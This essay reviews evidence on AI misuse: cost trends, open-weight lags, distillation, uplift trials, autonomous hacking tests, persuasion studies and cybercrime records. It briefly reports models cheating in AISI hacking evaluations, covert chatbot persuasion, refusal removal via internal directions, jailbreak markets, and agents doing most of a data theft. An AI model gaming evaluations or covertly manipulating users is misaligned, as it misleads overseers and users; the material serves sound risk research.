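In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that labelled the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes. Chips improve, so that a dollar buys about twice as many calculations every two years. Algorithms also improve, so that developers need fewer calculations for the same result. In image recognition, the number needed halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Their model combines the two:

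*performance = A(H(investment))*

H determines how many calculations a developer gets for its money, and A determines how much performance it gets from those calculations, provided it has enough data. When research improves either one, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. This is called the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, for the richest developers as well as the poorest, which is called the performance effect.

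The best available figure for language models is a few years old. *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports, based on a 2024 study, that better algorithms double what developers get out of their computing power about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Better chips contribute another factor of 1.4, so the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls roughly fourfold a year. The true rate could be much higher. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a far larger number, though the discussion below it gives reasons to think this is an overestimate.

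Suppose a dangerous ability would cost $400 million to train today, a large company spends $100 million on each model, and a small one spends $1 million. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the large company reaches the ability after one year and the small one after about 4.3 years. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between these two dates a "critical period", in which governments can prepare and developers can build defences. By the time the small company reaches the ability, the large company's $100 million buys training that would have cost $40 billion at the start, so the large company has probably found other abilities.

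Large developers therefore tend to encounter a dangerous ability first, but not always. Heim and Pilz note that a specialised model of how viral proteins interact with their hosts could help a weapons project without needing much computing power. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets barely improved them after that. Fake nudes may be near a similar ceiling, since making a picture more realistic can't add much harm if it already fools everyone.

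The model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone shares the improvements, but the leaders' budgets are growing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Someone with $1 million would have to wait about 3.8 years to match today's $200 million model. Next year's leading model would cost $700 million, and the wait to match it would be 4.7 years. People who train from scratch on a fixed budget therefore fall further behind the leaders each year, even though they can do more with the same money.

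Small gangs may also get less out of each new algorithm. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested several well-known improvements on a small language model. Three that work at any scale together cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only for developers with a lot of computing power. Josephson thinks advances that depend on scale in this way account for the great majority of past gains. His experiments used a tiny model by current standards and left out post-training, so the proportions are uncertain, but the results suggest that the fourfold figure overstates the benefit to a small gang.

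### Whether small budgets catch up

Three MIT researchers, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, expect the gap between rich and poor developers to close eventually. Their working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, uses "meek" to describe models trained on a small, fixed budget. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but its lead later shrinks even though the difference in spending keeps growing.

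The gap between rich and poor developers' models narrows because of diminishing returns. Loss here means how badly a model predicts text. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, and getting closer to it takes ever more computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 100-fold increase in computing halves the remaining distance. The poor developer's model is 1 unit above the floor, and the rich developer's, with 10,000 times the computing, is 0.25 above it, so the gap is 0.75. Then better chips and algorithms give both developers another 10,000-fold increase. Their models are now 0.25 and 0.06 above the floor, and the gap is 0.19. The rich developer can't restore its old lead by spending more, because the gap can never exceed the poor developer's distance from the floor.

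This argument is convincing for text prediction, but it is less clear that it holds for the abilities that matter most for misuse. The MIT researchers themselves mention contests, in which a small advantage can decide the result, and models that learn skills beyond imitating people. Much recent progress is of this last kind. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, in which the company's open-weight model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Its abilities kept improving as Reflection added computing power, "with no sign of a plateau". A plateau may still come, but a developer with $1,000 could not have afforded this training.

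In both arguments, almost everyone can eventually afford a given level of AI ability. The arguments differ on whether the richest developers will still be far ahead by then, which matters mainly for defence. If a cheap model can help someone plan a poisoning, a better model makes the victims safer only if somebody is using it to protect them.

### The price of running a model

Most people who misuse AI will never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them, and it is falling faster than the cost of training. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 after one year and $455 after three.

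These figures are for running models and don't directly measure the cost of training them. At the fourfold rate above, a $1 million training run would still cost about $15,600 after three years.

A steady 13-fold annual fall is also a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If AI had first managed the $1 million task two years ago, the task would cost about $213,000 a year from now, nearly three times what a steady 13-fold fall would give. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

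Committing a crime also differs from answering test questions. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that open-ended work involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result, and that their cost probably falls much more slowly. The same objection applies to a fraud that needs a person to collect the money.

Lower running costs still affect misuse because they let each person make more attempts, whereas the earlier formula allowed only one. A fraudster with $1,000 to spend on conversations at $1 each can approach 1,000 people. If the price falls 13-fold, he can approach 13,000. If each conversation is as persuasive as before, the same number of fraudsters will have 13 times as many victims.

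### Models that anyone can download

Open release lets people use a model without paying to train it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other methods give similar or slightly longer lags. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was at least four months behind when it appeared in July, and more likely six, partly because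 he thought its test scores overstated its ability.

The lag in hacking ability matters more for misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was about seven months behind. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it comes from fewer scenarios, and that the simulated networks were undefended.

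Someone with $1 million would have to wait 3.8 years to match a leading model by training one, much longer than the few months' wait for a similar model with published weights. Small groups can therefore currently get near-leading abilities mainly because a few developers publish their weights. Falling training costs contribute indirectly by letting more companies build a model good enough to be worth releasing.

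Many people who can download an open model can't run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of the most expensive chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best models for an ordinary gaming computer up to a year behind the leaders. A criminal who wants the largest models can rent them, because almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, as Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* explains. The rental company might notice what he is doing, but nobody will if he runs a smaller model at home. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, notes that he can also get round the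 smaller model's safeguards.

### Copying a closed model

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

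Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of text for pre-training. If each contained 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be 16 billion. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion, about 1,500 times as many. So distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training, but it might save a good deal of post-training, where fairly few good examples can have a large effect. This fits Mowshowitz's view of Kimi K3. He thinks copying from Claude clearly contributed to the model's abilities but clearly doesn't come close to fully explaining them, since K3 was also the largest open model so far.

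Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may transfer dangerous abilities less well than ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than its general scores suggest, and offers distillation as a possible explanation. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for working attacks, which leaves few good examples to train on. If that is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones, though a developer who wanted those abilities could train for them separately.

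### When publishing a method helps attackers

Research also spreads through papers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) recommended that researchers in especially sensitive areas assess the risks before they publish, and consider sharing some results only with people they trust. This departed from the field's norm of open publication. The effect of such caution depends partly on how many attackers can use an idea but not come up with it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

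Josephson's distinction helps show who is in that zone for a general training method. A paper about a technique that helps only on tens of thousands of chips is of little use to a criminal gang. A hostile government may find it useful, but one with that many chips probably also has researchers who could find the technique themselves. DeepSeek, for example, had limited access to the best chips and trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1, largely through better algorithms. A technique that makes small models cheaper to train or run helps many more people, including some who could never have invented it.

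Publishing a model's weights widens access more than publishing a method, because the weights contain the result of the research and take far less skill to use. People whom Shevlane and Dafoe would have considered too unskilled to apply a new idea can apply it once somebody has built it into a model they can run.

If the leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, the access effect slows down, but their own advantage grows, which increases the danger that a few people will control the most capable systems. The MIT researchers expect controls on chips to become less effective as developers with small budgets catch up, and suggest that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. Such regulation would probably restrict a great deal of harmless work, since most efficiency research has no connection to crime.

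### Judging each release against the last

Companies that release open weights often argue that the marginal risk is low, because withholding a model stops almost nobody if an equally capable one is already available. This is a strong argument about a single release.

Reflection recently assessed Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, and rated it "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and hacking. The company defines this rating as causing no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats, "relative to comparable open-weight models". For biology, it compared Beam with 12 such models. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, while the median for a reference group of expert biologists was below 31%. The other open models scored between 48% and 61%, so Beam's score did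 not suggest that it added much risk beyond theirs.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

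That conclusion is reasonable for the typical participant. But the one person who scored 56 matters more for the risk of rare attacks, and ten people per model is far too few to tell how common such a person is. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. It could therefore test for marginal risk, meaning whether Beam was worse than Kimi K3, but not how much both models add to what a novice could do before either existed.

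When developers judge a new open-weight model by the risk it adds to existing ones, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines released its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*). Reflection then used Inkling as one of the baselines for judging Beam, and Beam can now serve as a baseline for later models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen questions, by 0.3 percentage points. That difference is probably noise, but the next developer's comparison starts from the new score.

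Suppose each release gives an attacker 5% more help than the best model already available, and each developer reasonably calls that immaterial. After 15 releases, attackers have about twice as much help as at the start, though no single decision looked dangerous. A stricter rule that no release may exceed the existing best would prevent this only if every developer followed it, because one careless developer can raise the baseline for the rest.

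Comparing models' abilities can also miss changes in access. Reflection says that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. Even if Beam can do nothing that those models can't, more people can afford to run it. Thinking Machines says that a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling made existing abilities easier to use, and retrained copies to comply with harmful requests to see what they could do without refusals.

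One remedy is to measure new models against a fixed baseline as well as a moving one. The fixed baseline could be what a novice can do with a search engine, or with the open models of a particular year. A series of small increases would then show up as a large total. But even if that total were alarming, withholding the next model would achieve little if the models responsible were already on thousands of computers.

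### The case for openness

Open models also reduce some of the dangers discussed in earlier sections, because outsiders can examine their weights and find problems that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Thinking Machines argues that researchers understand how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights. These researchers found, for instance, that changing a single direction in a model's internal state can remove its refusals, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Although attackers can use these findings, they can also keep developers from trusting a weak safeguard.

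Open weights also make it harder for a few companies, or a government that controls them, to decide what everyone else's AI will do. A ruler can censor chatbots more easily if there are only three of them. Open weights have large everyday benefits too. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a small company can adapt one to its own language or trade without fear that the supplier will withdraw it. Misuse of a model that writes good emails would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh these benefits, but if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, even a small chance of the novice succeeding might outweigh them.

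Most proposals for a compromise therefore decide how open to be model by model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines suggests releasing a capable model in stages: first to vetted defenders, then to the public through a monitored service, then to customers who can retrain it on the company's computers, and finally, if the evidence supports it, as a download. The company can withdraw access at any point before the last stage.

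The company also hopes to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data, though a model that reasons well enough might infer what is missing.

Staged release gives defenders time only until a comparable model is freely available elsewhere. The best open models are three to seven months behind the frontier, so a cautious developer may have less than half a year before another developer's open model makes its remaining stages pointless.

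## What tests show about more capable models and misuse

The timing of open releases matters for misuse only if generally more capable models are also better at helping people do harm. That seems likely, because a good chemistry tutor knows much of what a poisoner would want to know. But it isn't certain, since a model could get much better at mathematics without becoming more useful to a fraudster. The evidence ranges from written exams to simulated attacks that a model carries out by itself.

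### Written tests of dangerous knowledge

One widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A public test that asked how to make a weapon would teach people how to make one, so the questions cover closely related knowledge instead, such as an earlier step or a single component. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

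Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. A score near that level is fairly good evidence that a model knows too little to help. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to check whether a safety test measures anything separate from general ability. They took the results of 26 chatbots on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A standard statistical method then combined these into one capability score, weighted to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. That single number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by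 capability and by their results on a safety test, and compared the two rankings. The usual formula for this, when there are no ties, is

*ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on hazardous knowledge. Two models' ranks differ by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Ren and colleagues score every test so that higher means safer, so on their scale this example would be −0.9, meaning that more capable models tend to be less safe.

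Ren and colleagues found that two tests of how well chatbots satisfy their users correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the two "alignment" tests mostly measured capability. Ren and colleagues also note that more capable systems should cause fewer accidents but could do more harm when used maliciously. The chatbots they tested, such as Llama 3, are now well out of date. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of very different sizes and found that the larger ones had more hazardous knowledge, though the released versions still mostly refused dangerous requests.

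Recent models have done well on a harder exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why an experiment has gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. The experts' figure looks low partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a guess would be right about 3% of the time. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague.

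General progress therefore seems to make models better sources of dangerous knowledge. But an exam shows only how a model responds to exactly the right question. A beginner might not know what to ask, or what to do with the answer.

### Two trials with beginners

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities. It was still unclear how much this would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

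The non-profit Active Site ran the largest trial of that question so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

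Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This gap could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant either. It also got further before giving up or running out of time, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

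Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore plausibly range from lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

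Models of about the same age had a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered exam questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 could program, and each usually did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

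AI had a large effect on novices' accuracy, which rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, and those with AI outscored the experts. They also beat experts on two of the other three tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results.

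Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, though some may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

### Why the trials disagree

The obvious explanation is that people can't copy manual skill from a screen the way they can copy an answer. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people learn physical skills more easily by watching someone.

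But clumsiness explains less of the result than it first appeared to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the AI users as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 completed the task. Many of the other 44 had also asked for several wrong materials and then used those, so not all of them failed because of poor practical work. Only 29 had started the practical work with a combination that could have succeeded.

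On this count, 12 of the 29 people who had a chance of succeeding did so, a rate of 41% rather than 21%. The higher figure may overstate how well the whole group would have done, since the people who chose correctly were perhaps also the most careful at hands-on work. Still, bad advice clearly contributed to the failures. Hindustan Times quoted Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a repeat of the trial with newer models might well find a larger effect.

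Novices in both studies also got less help from the models than they could have. At Active Site, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. In the Scale AI study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices using AI averaged 25%. Someone who trusted the model completely would often have done better on the test, but might have done worse in the laboratory, where the advice was less reliable.

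AI's advantage in the Scale AI study did not appear on one long virology problem, for which the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper it was based on. AI users scored 53% and the others 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search the literature. If they are right, much of the models' help on that problem was in finding the right source, and a person who already has it gains little.

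The Active Site trial was also too small, given how few people finished in either group. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

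### Trials with newer models

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can finish careful trials. The Active Site experiment ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, though Reflection reports that some are under way. Reflection's own small trial of written plans found no statistically significant difference between Beam and Kimi K3.

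A far larger study of written plans came from Amazon in July 2026. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant course. Each played an attacker and planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had an AI model from the start and some had only a search engine. Others worked without the model on the first day and used it to improve their plan on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

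The researchers decided beforehand that help would count as material only if scores rose by at least a tenth of the scale, and by more than chance could explain, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised on the second day. Requiring both makes sense because many plans would improve with a second day's work even without AI. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and the biological ones improved the least. After Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse, a repeat of the test showed no material help with radiological plans either.

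AI helped novices a lot with biology questions but little with biological plans. This may be because an ordinary search engine is enough to write a plausible plan, or because one bad step spoils an otherwise better plan. The strict standard also excludes any improvement smaller than a tenth of the scale, and the experts were guessing whether a plan would work, since nobody could carry one out.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with computer analysis than with laboratory work, and that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. All of these trials tested people with little or no training, so they don't show how much a model would help experts. Trained chemists like Aum Shinrikyo's might gain less because they already know more, or gain more because they can tell when the model is wrong.

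Even a good measurement of how much AI helps in the laboratory would not show how much the number of attacks would change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold improvement. That is only a judgement, but it is sensible to expect the likelihood of an outbreak to rise less than laboratory performance, because an attacker also needs the will, the money and a way to avoid the police, and better technical advice does little to supply these.

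### Breaking into computers

Hacking requires no manual skill, so a model with the right tools can carry out a whole attack itself. Tests of hacking therefore resemble real attacks much more closely than tests in biology do.

Britain's AI Security Institute sets models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A figure of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

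Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend. The institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the institute's hardest category of tasks, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4.

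Other measurements are broadly similar. The research firm Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that their hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For ordinary software work, METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months. So hacking ability has grown about as fast as general programming ability, as one would expect if a model that understands software well can also find its weak points.

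The link is not perfect, however, as Kimi K3's weakness at hacking shows. Developers' training choices can apparently hold back or advance a particular ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that closed models have led the British institute's hacking tests since the tests began in 2023.

By September 2026 the leading closed models had improved again. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

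A real attack usually involves many steps in a row, so the British institute also built two simulated networks. One represents a company and takes 32 steps to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on the second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with a foothold inside. Failed attempts also had no consequences. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Against a real company, the first failure might set off an alarm and prevent a second attempt.

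Token limits in the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI lets a model process only 2.5 million tokens on each short task, to keep results comparable. It allowed up to 100 million on the simulated networks and thinks performance would probably have kept improving with more. A criminal gang or a government could set its own limit. However, AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July 2026, so a success may not always show the skill being tested.

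These tests are strong evidence that general progress has produced models that can carry out much of an attack on their own, but much weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed against a company that monitors its network.

### Persuasion

Fraudsters and propagandists need to change what people believe, and researchers can test directly how well AI does this with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

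Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to secret propaganda in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

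The two studies are compatible. A chatbot that is openly trying to persuade someone can spend the whole conversation on one subject and answer each objection. A covert one has to wait for the subject to come up, and may manage only a few sentences about it before the user moves on. If so, the owner of a popular chatbot would find it hard to change many minds secretly, but a campaign that can get people to sit through an argument could change quite a lot. A 1-point shift could still decide a close vote if the chatbot had enough users, but its owner would have to keep up the deception for weeks without anyone noticing.

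For fraud, the donations are the more worrying result, because the AI got people to give money. But canvassers usually ask for modest sums for a cause that people can look up. A fraudster may need his victim to send her savings to a stranger, perhaps after her bank and her children have warned her not to, and no ethics committee would let researchers test that.

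## What recorded crime, espionage and abuse show

Real crimes provide evidence that researchers couldn't ethically produce in experiments. Some fraudsters discuss their methods and earnings on forums that researchers can read, and AI companies can see part of what criminals and governments do with their models. Judging by the forums, AI has changed ordinary cybercrime fairly little. But at least one company has caught people whose AI agents did nearly all the work of robbing dozens of organisations.

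### What criminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected over more than 15 years. Their search terms included "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means getting a model to write a program from plain-language requests. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

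The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics that software had identified, and used a language model to pick out the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. About 80% of the model's choices were relevant, but on their own they would have been misleading, because the model searched only for coding discussions and the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

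People who could already program found chatbots useful, mostly for routine work they would once have done by searching the web for an error message. Many of their success stories were about day jobs or hobbies. Beginners struggled because they couldn't tell which part of a broken program to fix. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better.

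Beginners also needed AI less than one might expect. Ready-made attack scripts already circulate on these forums, some of them free, so a better coding model mostly gives criminals something they already had. They are limited more by the dull parts of the business, such as managing customers, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into cash. Interest in chatbots sold specifically for crime faded after early 2024, and most users turned to mainstream products.

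AI made more difference to people who already depended on volume. They used it to fill websites with articles to attract advertising money, to run fake social media accounts and to keep up romance scams. One user described answering his customers in a cloned voice and, if they were still suspicious, appearing on a video call with a fake face. But most of these methods still took a lot of manual work, and some brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

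### Safeguards and crowded markets

Forum users complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, whose developers can't block jailbreaks after release, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues also point to a seller who charged $1 for a fake nude in 2023. People presumably would not have paid even that if they could easily have made the picture themselves.

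They call this compelling evidence that safeguards slow down large-scale abuse by beginners. It is good evidence that safeguards annoy people, but perhaps weaker evidence about the total amount of abuse, because someone with a working jailbreak has a reason not to mention it in public, where the company might see it.

Criminals also made each other's work harder. Website spammers reported that their income fell starting in 2024, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. Romance scammers thought that their targets had become more suspicious, and that some lonely people now preferred to talk to a chatbot. A few concluded that being a real person had become a selling point.

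This kind of saturation limits criminals' profits more reliably than it limits harm. A spammer who earns half as much from each page may publish twice as many, and Hughes and colleagues found people using AI in this way to make up for lower returns.

They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which raised the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads from the new period. From January, forum users took up Claude for coding in large numbers, much as ordinary programmers did. They still used it mainly for general programming, and beginners still complained that it took expertise to get anything useful. Many people announced a finished program and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In a typical thread about personal finances, some users mentioned topping up their income from fraud with low-paid manual work.

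The paper's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could buy an automated criminal gang and leave it running. In "vibercrime", AI helps with coding and administration, but the criminal business stays much the same. Hughes and colleagues found a little of both, in much more mundane forms than the names suggest. Their main advice to governments and police is "don't panic", but they consider harassment, especially of women, more urgent.

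### Intrusions that agents mostly carried out

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One set involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay.

One affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to other businesses, and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. The affiliate then copied a store of login tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password. The theft took about 34 hours and yielded more than 2,100 sets of tokens from more than 40 corporate customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

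In operations like this, a person typically chooses the target and gives the agent a general goal, such as finding valuable data. The agent examines the unfamiliar system, writes and runs small programs, summarises what it found and tries again until it has finished. The person then reviews what the agent took and demands money. Anthropic says the operator may very often not understand the victim's systems at all.

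The forum beginners had mostly got stuck when a program failed and they didn't know why. An agent can read the error and try something else, so newer tools may remove this obstacle, which the forum study found in 2024 and 2025. But the affiliates were hardly beginners, as their collective had already carried out several large data thefts.

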